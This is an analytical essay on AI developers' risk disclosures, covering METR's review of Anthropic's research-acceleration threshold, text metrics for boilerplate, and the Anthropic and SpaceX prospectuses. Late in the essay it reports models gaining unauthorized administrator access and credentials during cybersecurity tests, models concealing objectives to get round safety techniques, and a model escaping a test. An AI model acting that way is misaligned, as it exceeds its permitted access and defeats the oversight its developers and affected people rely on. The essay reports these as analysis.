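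METR's own estimate is also uncertain. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a rate closer to 1.3 or 3 times the old one. An index that combines many benchmarks gave 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of it gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. An evaluator who doesn't know the true figure can therefore still show that a company's wording is more confident than its evidence.

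### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe the same risk to investors. The table gives the wordings in order, as Brinsa and Zinner quote them. A system card is the safety report a developer publishes with a model.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Public risk report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
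| 26 October | Prospectus | Anthropic may not notice a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred" |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and has missed an acceleration before |
| 5 November | METR's review | The models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
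| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic has determined "that we have met this threshold" |

Anthropic based its 10 November determination on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and expressly not on what it had observed from current models, so the statement doesn't contradict the previous day's system card. The second amendment also dropped a line saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

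The determination came five days after METR's review, but the timing doesn't prove that the review caused it. Three days before the review came out, Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold. METR could have influenced that wording too, since its staff had been working at Anthropic since August and Anthropic had the right to redact their work before publication.

Anthropic had other reasons to revise its position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the company had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in a system card six weeks earlier, and at about 1.7 in another. Its lawyers also had to consider the liability for omissions from a registration statement. Anthropic's stated reason also differs from METR's criticism, which concerned models that existed in July, while Anthropic was writing about future models.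 But a company that had privately accepted the criticism might still prefer to give a reason that didn't reopen its August statement, so the stated reason doesn't establish whether the criticism prompted the revision.

An earlier review is better evidence that METR's work can affect what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the argument didn't adequately support the conclusion. It published an updated review alongside the original to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text.

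A change in a disclosure's wording is not yet a change in what the developer does. In the second amendment, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Under its policy, the steps it plans to take at that point include recording critical AI-development activity and using AI to look for concerning behaviour by staff and AI systems. Outsiders could later ask whether Anthropic had taken these steps, but only if they knew it had met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a researcher who followed only those pages could have missed that the threshold had been met.

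On 6 November, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's published report, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. METR's publication therefore let at least one person outside the project apply Anthropic's policy and reach a verdict four days before the company announced its own.

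### Who pays the evaluator and who controls the redactions

METR took no payment from Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews.

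Reviewers who take no payment from the developer avoid the conflict of interest that corrupted audits in Gujarat, but someone else has to fund their work. If a law required such a review of every frontier developer every year, lawmakers couldn't count on donors to pay for it.

An unpaid evaluator can still depend on the company for access. Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, but it could decline individual requests and didn't have to invite METR back. METR's published criticism suggests that this dependence hasn't silenced it, but readers can't know whether an evaluator softened a criticism to keep its access. A law could remove much of that pressure by giving evaluators a right to specified records, such as test logs and drafts of the risk report.

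Anthropic's control over publication mattered more in this case than money did. The extent of the redactions varied widely across three of METR's assessments in 2026:

- In a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR reported that no further redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from what it noted in the text (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*).
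- Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but it made no redactions.
- For the November assessment, Anthropic shared much more data and could redact anything that wasn't already public. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

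The most thorough of these checks therefore produced some of the conclusions that are hardest for outsiders to verify. This is partly unavoidable, because an evaluator that sees more confidential information has more that it can't publish. METR did keep the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

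Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold confidential details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Brinsa recounts that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, and there is a safety argument for it, since a rival that learned how to speed up its research might do so. But the same redactions would also hide evidence that embarrassed Anthropic, and readers can't tell how often the confidential details are also embarrassing. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

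The 10 November determination is even harder to check. Anthropic now relies partly on its expectations of future models, and METR lists forecasts for such models among the material it couldn't publish. Zinner points out that the prospectus doesn't identify those models, or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them and when. An evaluator could compare the August statement with figures that already existed. But a forecast can be honest and still turn out wrong, so even an evaluator who sees everything can check only whether Anthropic really made it and had reasonable grounds for it.

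A law could let developers propose redactions but leave the decision to a regulator who has read the full report. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions, but he accepts that they were necessary to get the report at all, and he wants Congress to see the complete version. Any official body that held it would need staff who could understand the evidence, as well as security strong enough to keep the report from rivals and hackers. The law could also make redactions expire. Details of how Anthropic sped up its research in 2026 may be worth little to a competitor by 2028, and publishing them then would let other researchers judge whether METR had interpreted the evidence correctly.

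## Testing the text for boilerplate

Readers can test whether a risk disclosure is boilerplate by counting the specific facts it contains and measuring how much of its wording appears elsewhere. Most readers have only the published text, and few disclosures will ever get as much attention as METR's staff gave Anthropic, where they spent eleven weeks assessing how fast the company's research was moving. Researchers have run such text tests on tens of thousands of annual reports, but studies of AI risk disclosure have mostly just counted how many companies mention AI risk.

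### Specificity: counting names, dates and amounts

Specificity measures how often a text names something in particular. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, used software to count seven kinds of item: people, places, organizations, percentages, sums of money, times and dates. They divided the count by the number of words. Their list leaves out products, but the danger from an AI developer often depends on which model it is writing about, so a test for AI should include them:

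specificity = 100 × (named people, places, organizations and products + dates, times, percentages and sums of money) ÷ total words

The result is the number of specific items per 100 words. Here are two paragraphs an AI developer might write about the same danger. The company, model and testers are fictional.

> *Generic:* Our models may produce harmful or inaccurate results. Any such results could harm our reputation and our business, and our safeguards may not prevent them.

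> *Specific:* In March 2026, Northgate Labs found that our Halden 3 model produced harmful results in 7% of its tests. We spent $4 million on new safeguards and delayed the release in Europe until June 2026.

The generic paragraph has 25 words and no specific items, so it scores 0. The other has 35 words and seven specific items: two dates, an organization (Northgate Labs), a product (Halden 3), a percentage, a sum of money and a place. It scores 100 × 7 ÷ 35, or 20. Hope and colleagues would not count the product, which would lower the score to about 17.

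### Similarity: comparing the words of two texts

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine between two documents' word counts. Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen (2018), in *Lazy Prices*, a study they published in final form in 2020, used it to compare each company's filings with those of the year before. The formula is:

cosine = Σ(a × b) ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²)

For each word, a is the number of times it appears in the first text and b the number of times it appears in the second. Σ means the sum over all words. Two texts with no words in common score 0, and two that use the same words in the same proportions score 1.

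The two paragraphs about Halden's developer share five words:

| Word | Generic (a) | Specific (b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|
| our | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| results | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| and | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| harmful | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| safeguards | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | 10 |

The bottom half of the formula uses every word, shared or not. In the generic paragraph, the squared word counts add up to 43: 16 for "our", 4 each for "may", "results" and "and", and 1 for each of the other 15 words. In the specific paragraph they also add up to 43, with 9 for "in", 4 for "2026" and 1 for each of the other 30 words. The cosine is 10 ÷ (√43 × √43), or 0.23. More than half of the 10 comes from "our" and "and", so a tester may want to remove filler words first.

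A reader can compare a company's risk section with a competitor's, to see whether the industry shares its wording, or with the company's own section from last year, to see whether anyone has updated it. Suppose the developer reuses the generic paragraph next year and changes only "could harm" to "may harm". The cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.98, which correctly suggests a copy. If the developer instead changes the first sentence to "Our models did produce harmful or inaccurate results," the similarity is again 0.98, although the company has now admitted that the harm it warned about has occurred. A high score is therefore a reason to check which words changed.

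### Whether risk factors tell investors anything

Risk factors were informative when they were new to annual reports. A 2014 study by Campbell and co-authors counted the risk-related words in the section that the SEC had required since 2005. As Hope and colleagues summarize it, companies that used more of these words later had more volatile share prices, even after allowing for past volatility. Companies with heavy debts also wrote more about debt. So even when the text is vague, its length can be informative, because companies in more danger write more.

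Hope and colleagues then asked whether specific text was more useful than vague text. They used software to count specific items in 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. The average risk section had about five per 100 words, fewer than the rest of the report. To check the software, they had accounting students rate how specific a sample of risk sections was. The correlation between the students' ratings and the software's was 0.51, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so the software is a rough guide to what a person would consider specific.

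When a company's risk section was more specific, its share price moved more, up or down, in the three days around the filing. The effect was small: a fairly large increase in specificity (one standard deviation) went with 0.08 percentage points of extra movement, when the average movement was about 4%. It doesn't seem to reflect a lasting difference between companies. When Hope and colleagues compared each company's 2006 specificity score with price movements around its filings from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section, the relationship disappeared. Figures and dates accounted for most of the effect, while names of people, places and organizations had no significant effect on their own.

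Specific text also seemed to help professional analysts. Morgan Stanley analysts publish an optimistic, a pessimistic and a central valuation for each company they cover. A wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic valuations should mean that the central one is more likely to be wrong. Hope and colleagues found this pattern for the fifth of companies with the most specific risk factors, but not for the fifth with the least specific.

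These results may not apply to AI developers. Companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specific risk factors, probably to avoid helping competitors. The stronger share-price reaction appeared only among companies that reported no research spending, a group that includes no AI developers. However, the difference in share-price reaction between the two groups was not statistically significant, so it could be chance.

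### How risk sections became longer and emptier

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, analysed 75,991 annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The median report grew from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000, while the amount of boilerplate tripled. They used software to sort the text into 150 topics, and three accounted for almost all the growth: risk factors, internal controls, and the valuation of assets at market prices. Text on each of the three grew sharply when a new rule required it. The SEC's risk-factor rule evidently produced the extra text on risk factors, because a sample of annual reports from companies outside the United States, which the rule didn't cover, had almost no text on that topic and no growth in it.

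The table compares the typical risk-factor passage with text on subjects other than compliance, such as sales, property or loans. Dyer and colleagues counted a sentence as boilerplate if it contained a four-word phrase that was extremely common across companies that year. They counted it as repeated if it contained an eight-word phrase from the same company's previous report.

| | Risk-factor text | Text on other subjects |
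|---|---|---|
| Specific items per 1,000 words | 14 | 54 |
| Share of words in boilerplate sentences | 29% | 23% |
| Share of words in repeated sentences | 86% | 65% |

Risk-factor text used only slightly more stock phrases than the rest of the report. It stood out because it had about a quarter as many specific items and because companies copied so much of it from the year before. A company can evidently write vaguely in its own words, and a test based only on phrases shared with other companies would miss this.

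The 14 items per 1,000 words is also far lower than the 50 per 1,000 that Hope and colleagues found, but the two studies measured different text. Hope and colleagues scored the whole risk section after removing filler words, which raises the ratio, while Dyer and colleagues scored paragraphs anywhere in the report that their software identified as typical risk language. A regulator should therefore choose one method and compare only scores from that method. It should also look at the raw count, because a company that adds ten useful facts and 2,000 words of padding gets a worse score than before. Hope and colleagues found something similar after 2006, when companies gave more specific details each year but added other words faster.

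Dyer and colleagues also found that companies often responded to less relevant new requirements with especially repetitive text full of boilerplate. If lawmakers required every listed company to discuss AI risk, they should expect a lot of such text from companies with little to report. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, advises readers not to draw strong conclusions from any single result in such a broad study.

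### The changes that investors missed

Because companies copy most of their risk factors, the passages they rewrite deserve attention. Cohen and colleagues compared US companies' annual and quarterly filings from 1995 to 2014 with those of a year earlier, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.87. Companies that made large changes to their text went on to have lower profits and more bankruptcies. About 86% of the changes were negative in tone.

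Investors mostly failed to notice the changes when the filings came out. Share prices didn't react then, but fell over the following months as the bad news emerged. An investor who had bought shares in companies that barely changed their filings, and bet against those that changed them most, would have earned an extra 0.34% to 0.58% a month. When Cohen and colleagues counted only changes to the risk factors, the extra return reached 1.88% a month. That is the most striking of the paper's many estimates, so the lower range is a safer guide.

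One of their examples is Baxter, a medical products company. Its annual report of February 2010 mentioned its Colleague infusion pump almost three times as often as the previous year's report, and used the word "recall" 50% more often. The share price didn't move. In late April and early May, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules on such pumps and then that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20% in about two weeks.

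Prices adjusted sooner when many investors had downloaded the old and new reports together. Readers also coped better when the text itself made the comparison, with phrases such as "compared to last year". Quarterly reports, which contain updates to the risk factors, provide similar evidence. *The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found that companies that published an update had lower returns around the filing date than companies that didn't. Investors probably reacted because the new information wasn't buried in old text. An AI disclosure rule could make new information easy to find at little expense by requiring developers to publish a marked-up copy that shows every change since the last report.

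*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) cites a finding by Beatty, Cheng and Zhang that the market's response to unexpected risk-factor disclosures had weakened. Risk factors may have lost value because companies were disclosing less that was useful, or investors may have stopped reading them. The evidence from Cohen and colleagues favours the second explanation, at least for passages that changed.

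### Courts and regulators reward generic text

The safe harbour for forecasts already gives companies a reason to write long lists of warnings. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* examined more than 500 rulings from 1996 to 2015 in lawsuits over company forecasts. Judges were less likely to rule a company's warnings inadequate when the warnings were longer and less specific, even though Congress had said that boilerplate should earn no protection. One judge who ruled for Motorola noted that its risk factors ran to more than eight pages. Another approved a company's warnings because they were almost identical to wording that an appeals court had already accepted.

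Similarly, SEC staff were less likely to criticize risk factors that used the standard wording of the company's industry. A director at a Big Four accounting firm told the researchers that the firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC comments, which it can use to estimate whether a client's text will prompt a letter from the SEC.

These are correlations, and the court results cover only companies that were sued. Even so, an official who asks AI developers for specific warnings may be asking them to give up wording that has worked in court.

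### Counting AI risk across companies

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) conducted the largest study of AI risk in company filings, *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* They searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US-listed companies for terms such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". Only two of the 385 matches they checked by hand had nothing to do with AI.

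The share of companies that named AI in their risk factors rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024, mostly after 2022. The share that mentioned AI in their business description grew much more slowly, from 12% to nearly 25%. As a result, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not as part of their business, while only 7% did the reverse.

That 26% could reflect real concern about AI risk or boilerplate. A bank that doesn't use AI may still have reason to fear criminals who use it to imitate customers' voices. But a company might also add a paragraph about AI because its competitors have one and a warning has almost no downside. The count doesn't distinguish these cases, because one sentence is enough to put a company in the 43%. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found an average of only 2.7 distinct sentences about AI risk per company in the 2024 reports.

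Large companies are more likely to mention AI risks. The rise from 12% to 72% of S&P 500 companies that White & Case cited comes from the research group The Conference Board, which put the 2024 share at 58%. The 72% covers reports filed by mid-August 2025, but most of those described 2024, so it is best compared with the 43% for all companies. S&P 500 companies most often named damage to their reputation (38%), followed by cybersecurity (20%).

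The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) reports a surge in AI risk disclosure since 2023 among 350 large European companies, with banks and other financial companies contributing most. European companies tended to describe AI as making cyberattacks worse. On regulation, they wrote more than American companies about the documentation and controls that new laws would require, while American companies stressed the difficulty of dealing with rules that differ from place to place. Sage's master's thesis, *Constructing Legitimacy Through AI Disclosure* (2025), examined 100 companies' reports for 2024 and similarly found that those outside the United States wrote more often about ethics and regulation.

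Different laws may explain part of this contrast, but a company can write about controls without having good ones. The Conference Board expects that European companies will in future differ mainly in whether they can provide evidence of the controls behind their warnings.

### What 50 companies wrote about AI

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also read the AI risk factors of 50 companies for 2024. They chose the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies at random, and another 20 that had named AI as a risk for the first time that year without mentioning it in their business description. After headings and other text that described no risk were removed, two of the researchers separately labelled the remaining 444 sentences.

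Most of the sentences were about the law, such as the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act, or competition, such as the fear of adopting AI too slowly. Companies also wrote about harm to society, but usually harm that somebody else would cause. Of the 40 companies outside the technology group, 23 mentioned risks in a category made up largely of cyberattacks by people using AI.

The study found that none of the 50 companies disclosed risks from dangerous capabilities in AI systems themselves, environmental harm from AI, or job losses caused by it. These gaps are unremarkable for a retailer or a property company, but the technology group included Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, which build advanced models. The omissions may be lawful, since a risk to outsiders can fall short of materiality, but readers could not learn about the most severe dangers from these annual reports.

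Boilerplate was common in all three groups. The big technology companies tended to blame third parties, such as customers who misuse a model or suppliers of faulty data, and rarely acknowledged that their own design choices might contribute. When they mentioned flaws such as bias or inaccuracy, they usually treated them as hypothetical.

Some of the franker passages came from companies that are not known for building frontier models. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, admitted that neither its manager nor the companies it invests in could fully validate how AI turns inputs into outputs. Cognizant, an IT services company, wrote that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias took significant investment and could reduce its profit margins. An investor at least learns from this that safety work costs money and that the company expects to pay for it.

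Many of the disclosures gave little or no detail about what the company was doing to reduce the risk. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues didn't count how many, and they acknowledge that they had no systematic measure of boilerplate, so their study provides no reliable percentage for either. A follow-up could fairly easily record, for each risk a company names, whether it also names a safeguard and reports any result. Companies would have a fair excuse for a low score, because Item 105 asks them to describe their risks but not their safeguards.

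### How a text score can mislead

The paragraph about Halden 3 would still score 20 if Northgate Labs had never tested the model. Hope and colleagues assume that companies can withhold details but can't invent them. But Presto's claim that over 95% of orders needed no intervention was highly specific and still misleading.

True details can also be useless. Suppose the developer adds one sentence to its generic paragraph: "Regulators in California, New York, Illinois and Europe may fine us." The paragraph now has four place names in 36 words, so its specificity rises from 0 to 11, but readers still learn nothing about the developer's models. Even the Halden paragraph leaves out the most important fact, whether the $4 million of new safeguards worked.

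A low score can make a developer look more careless than it is. A developer may run excellent tests and describe them in a separate safety report, while its securities lawyers keep the annual report vague. It may also withhold details that would help a competitor or a criminal. A reader should check whether the facts appear in another document before concluding that the company is careless.

Language models make both measures easier to defeat. A company once had to pay somebody to gather names and dates and work them into a warning. A lawyer can now give a model some press releases and last year's risk factors and get several pages of specific-sounding prose in a minute. The model can also reword an old paragraph enough to make it less similar to last year's text, even if nothing in the business has changed. Hope, Dyer, Cohen and their colleagues all studied filings from 2014 or earlier,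 when rewriting a risk section took effort and so was better evidence that something had happened.

If a regulator rewarded high scores, companies would soon write text to achieve them. It would do better to use the scores privately to decide which filings its staff should read first. Language models can also help by listing every checkable factual claim in a filing. Staff could then pick a few at random and ask for the records behind them. For the Halden paragraph, they would ask for Northgate Labs' report, the invoices for the $4 million and the results of any tests run after the new safeguards were added.

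## Reading what AI developers have filed

Software can count the names and dates in a warning, but a person has to judge whether they matter. Five questions cover most of what an outsider needs to check a warning or act on it:

1. Does the passage describe an event that has happened? "Did" commits the company to a fact, while "could" commits it to almost nothing.
2. Does it identify a model or a test? A reader can then look up the developer's safety report on that model.
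3. Does it describe a measure the company has taken? A filter that is already running counts, but a commitment to responsible development doesn't.
4. Does it identify who decides? The answer should be a person or body with power over that danger, such as the power to hold back a release.
5. Does it state what would make the company stop? A test result that would delay a launch counts, but a promise to "consider" further steps doesn't.

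The answers should all concern the same danger, because otherwise a company could pass just by naming a model on one page and an unrelated committee on another. A company can answer no to most of these questions and still comply with the law, because Item 105 only requires it to explain how a risk affects the company or its shares.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic made its Form S-1 public on 26 October 2026. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic's risk section is about 69,800 words long and would take nearly five hours to read.

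The most widely quoted sentence appears in full in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". For this sentence, the answer to all five questions is no. In it, Anthropic names no event or model and does not specify what the safeguards are or who at the company is concerned.

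Anthropic was more specific about what had already gone wrong. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight. An outsider with access to the test logs could check that statement.

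Anthropic also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", and that its most capable models had shown abilities that could help people develop chemical or biological weapons. A Californian company has a legal reason to write "have been", because the rulings against Alphabet and Facebook made it risky to describe past events as mere possibilities.

One of the more useful passages in Anthropic's S-1 bears on how far readers can trust reassuring results from the company's later tests. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its models increasingly perform its research, "including our safety research", so a model with unintended aims could undermine that work. Its models have also become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives. Anthropic warned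 that its ability to measure whether models have the aims it intended "may decline as a result".

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains in detail who chooses the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The co-founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

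This arrangement weakens one way disclosure could change what developers do. An Anthropic shareholder who is alarmed by the risk factors can sell, but ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders or choose most of the board. The cover also doesn't identify who can stop a model's release.

The filing gives little sign that Anthropic would stop unilaterally. In Mowshowitz's reading, the company will accept outside evaluators on its premises but will slow its AI development only if the whole industry does. Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its research. Mills notes that the company admits capabilities may "advance more rapidly" than its ability to develop matching safety measures.

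The financial pages contain another reason to doubt that Anthropic would pause. Its commitments to buy and lease computing power and other infrastructure came to about $895.4 billion in the November amendment, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Spread evenly over two decades, that would be about $11 billion a quarter. Some of the agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. If Anthropic stopped training new models for three months, it could use some of the spare capacity to serve customers, but it would still have to pay for the rest.

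Anthropic has accepted a large commercial cost to limit how one customer uses its models. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using its technology after the company refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with the company in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do it "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. The dispute is good evidence that Anthropic will give up business to restrict some uses of its models, but not that it would delay building a more capable one.

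### SpaceX's warnings about Grok

SpaceX acquired xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. In its prospectus, published in May, SpaceX warned about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters and can produce sexual images or crude voice replies, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. SpaceX had also set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some of which could come from complaints about sexualized images made with Grok.

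This warning is specific, and it does better on the second question than Anthropic's sentence about existential risk. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*, called SpaceX's disclosures about Grok "unvarnished". But SpaceX wrote of "potential nonconsensual or exploitative imagery", according to *SpaceX Warns That Grok's NSFW AI Is Risky Business* (2026), while several governments were already investigating such images. Someone who read only that passage might think the harm had not yet happened.

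SpaceX did disclose the investigations. In April, Satter, Wang and Dastin, reporting for Reuters, reviewed a draft of the prospectus and found a warning that the company could lose access to some markets because of the inquiries. That makes it harder to argue that SpaceX misled investors as a whole. It also partly answers the fifth question, although regulators would be the ones stopping the company.

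On the fourth question, the cover of SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that Elon Musk will be able to control the outcome of shareholder votes, including the election of the board. A worried investor in SpaceX therefore has no more power to force a change than one in Anthropic.

### OpenAI and the listed technology companies

OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026). By late October, its share sale was expected in 2027 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Until it files publicly, investors can apply the five questions to its safety reports, but SEC rules on what a prospectus must contain don't cover those reports.

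Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read annual reports for 2024 from big technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, and found that the companies usually treated flaws as hypothetical and disclosed no risks from dangerous capabilities. The comparison with Anthropic isn't entirely fair, because those reports are older and companies face more liability for omissions from a registration statement than from an annual report.

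Meta's next annual report, due in early 2027, will allow a better comparison. In July 2026 Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, reported that a model had escaped from a test. If the annual report's risk factors warn only that models "could" escape, Meta will be using the kind of wording that led to Alphabet's $350 million settlement.

The table applies the questions to six sets of warnings. The answers in every row but the first rely on what journalists and researchers have quoted or described. A dash means that the journalists and researchers mention nothing relevant to the question.

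| Warning | Event? | Model or test? | Measure taken? | Who decides? | What would make it stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existential risk | No | No | No | No | No |
| Anthropic, break-ins during tests | Yes | Yes, cybersecurity tests | Checked for other goals and evasion | – | – |
| Anthropic, faster AI research (November amendment) | Not yet | Its safety policy's threshold | – | – | – |
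| SpaceX, Grok's modes | No, "potential" imagery | Yes, two named modes | – | – | – |
| SpaceX, investigations | Yes | Images made with Grok | – | Regulators | Loss of access to some markets |
| Large technology companies, 2024 | Usually hypothetical | – | Often little or no detail | – | – |

The last two columns are the emptiest, and the only substantive answers in them concern regulators. Anthropic's threshold for faster research comes close to a stopping point, but crossing it leads to more monitoring, and in February the company dropped its promise to pause training. Securities lawyers also have good reason to leave the last column blank. If a company tells investors which test result would delay a launch, it can be sued for launching anyway, and its share price can fall if it does delay.

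### The argument over Anthropic's warnings

Many journalists found Anthropic's filing extraordinary. Mills called the document "unusually candid" and its warnings "the wildest IPO risk factors in history", and Nolan also thought they were perhaps the wildest ever. The content of the warnings justifies this reaction better than their length does. In Mills's comparison of technology companies' filings, Meta's risk factors ran to 15,600 words, less than a quarter of Anthropic's. But those of Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, ran to 50,400 words and, unlike Anthropic's, apparently didn't mention the end of humanity.

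In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026), dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, objected that almost all those words concerned harm to shareholders. He found that the prospectus mentioned catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. He is right about the text, though the main cause is Item 105, which doesn't require companies to disclose more than risks to investors.

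Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about harm to people other than its investors. Anthropic could include this in a report it already has to make. It is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people the company affects. Delaware law requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures on this describe its efforts instead of the results.

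His most useful suggestion concerns workplaces that rely on AI. The statement would identify who checks the AI's work and state whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it. A developer could put these factual questions to its large customers. He notes that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills.

Other parts of the proposal would be harder to turn into a duty for one company. Chakravorti has compiled a register of 103 AI risks with Oxfam, and he suggests comparing it with the prospectus to find what the prospectus leaves out. His examples include people in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. The Dutch scandal happened before Anthropic released its first model, and the Kenyan labelling was for OpenAI. A government could use such a register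 to decide which questions to ask, but each developer would have to answer them about its own products.

Mowshowitz criticized the filing for a different reason. He thought Anthropic had mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary, and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He described S-1s as mostly repetitive boilerplate, but said some parts matter.

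These judgements are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. Mills compared Anthropic's disclosures with those of other companies selling shares, Chakravorti with what the public would want to know, and Mowshowitz with what Anthropic itself believes. The last comparison is the best test of candour, because a company that privately expects a disaster can publish a much franker prospectus than a software maker's and still be holding back.

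Mowshowitz also thought that Anthropic was understating its willingness to pay for safety. If so, the filing makes the company look less careful than it is, which is the opposite of safety-washing. A developer has reasons to do both, since customers and officials may like to hear that it would delay a product for safety, while investors may worry about the lost sales. Readers who want to know how careful a developer is should compare what it tells investors with what it tells everyone else, and be suspicious of any promise it makes to only one audience.

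### What Anthropic's researchers had said in September

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that AI developers were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on giving models the aims their developers intend (alignment science), publicly agreed. According to the website The State of AI, Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and said the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

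The prospectus came out less than seven weeks later. The table compares it with what Hubinger and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in public.

| Subject | Said in public | Wording in the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| Who is worried | Hubinger: "we" | "Concerns have been raised" |
| Chance of human extinction | Hubinger: above 10% within the decade | AI "could" pose existential risks |
| Preparation | Hubinger: no plan yet for superintelligence | The danger arises without "appropriate safeguards" |
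| Timing | Amodei: in 6 to 12 months, AI might lead agents that could take over the internet | AI "could" take harmful actions at scale, no date given |

The most important difference is in the third row. A reader of Anthropic's sentence could assume that appropriate safeguards exist and that the risk is somebody failing to use them, but Hubinger wrote that nobody at the company yet knew how to make superintelligence safe. Anthropic admits elsewhere in the filing that its current safeguards are incomplete, which partly corrects the impression its sentence could give.

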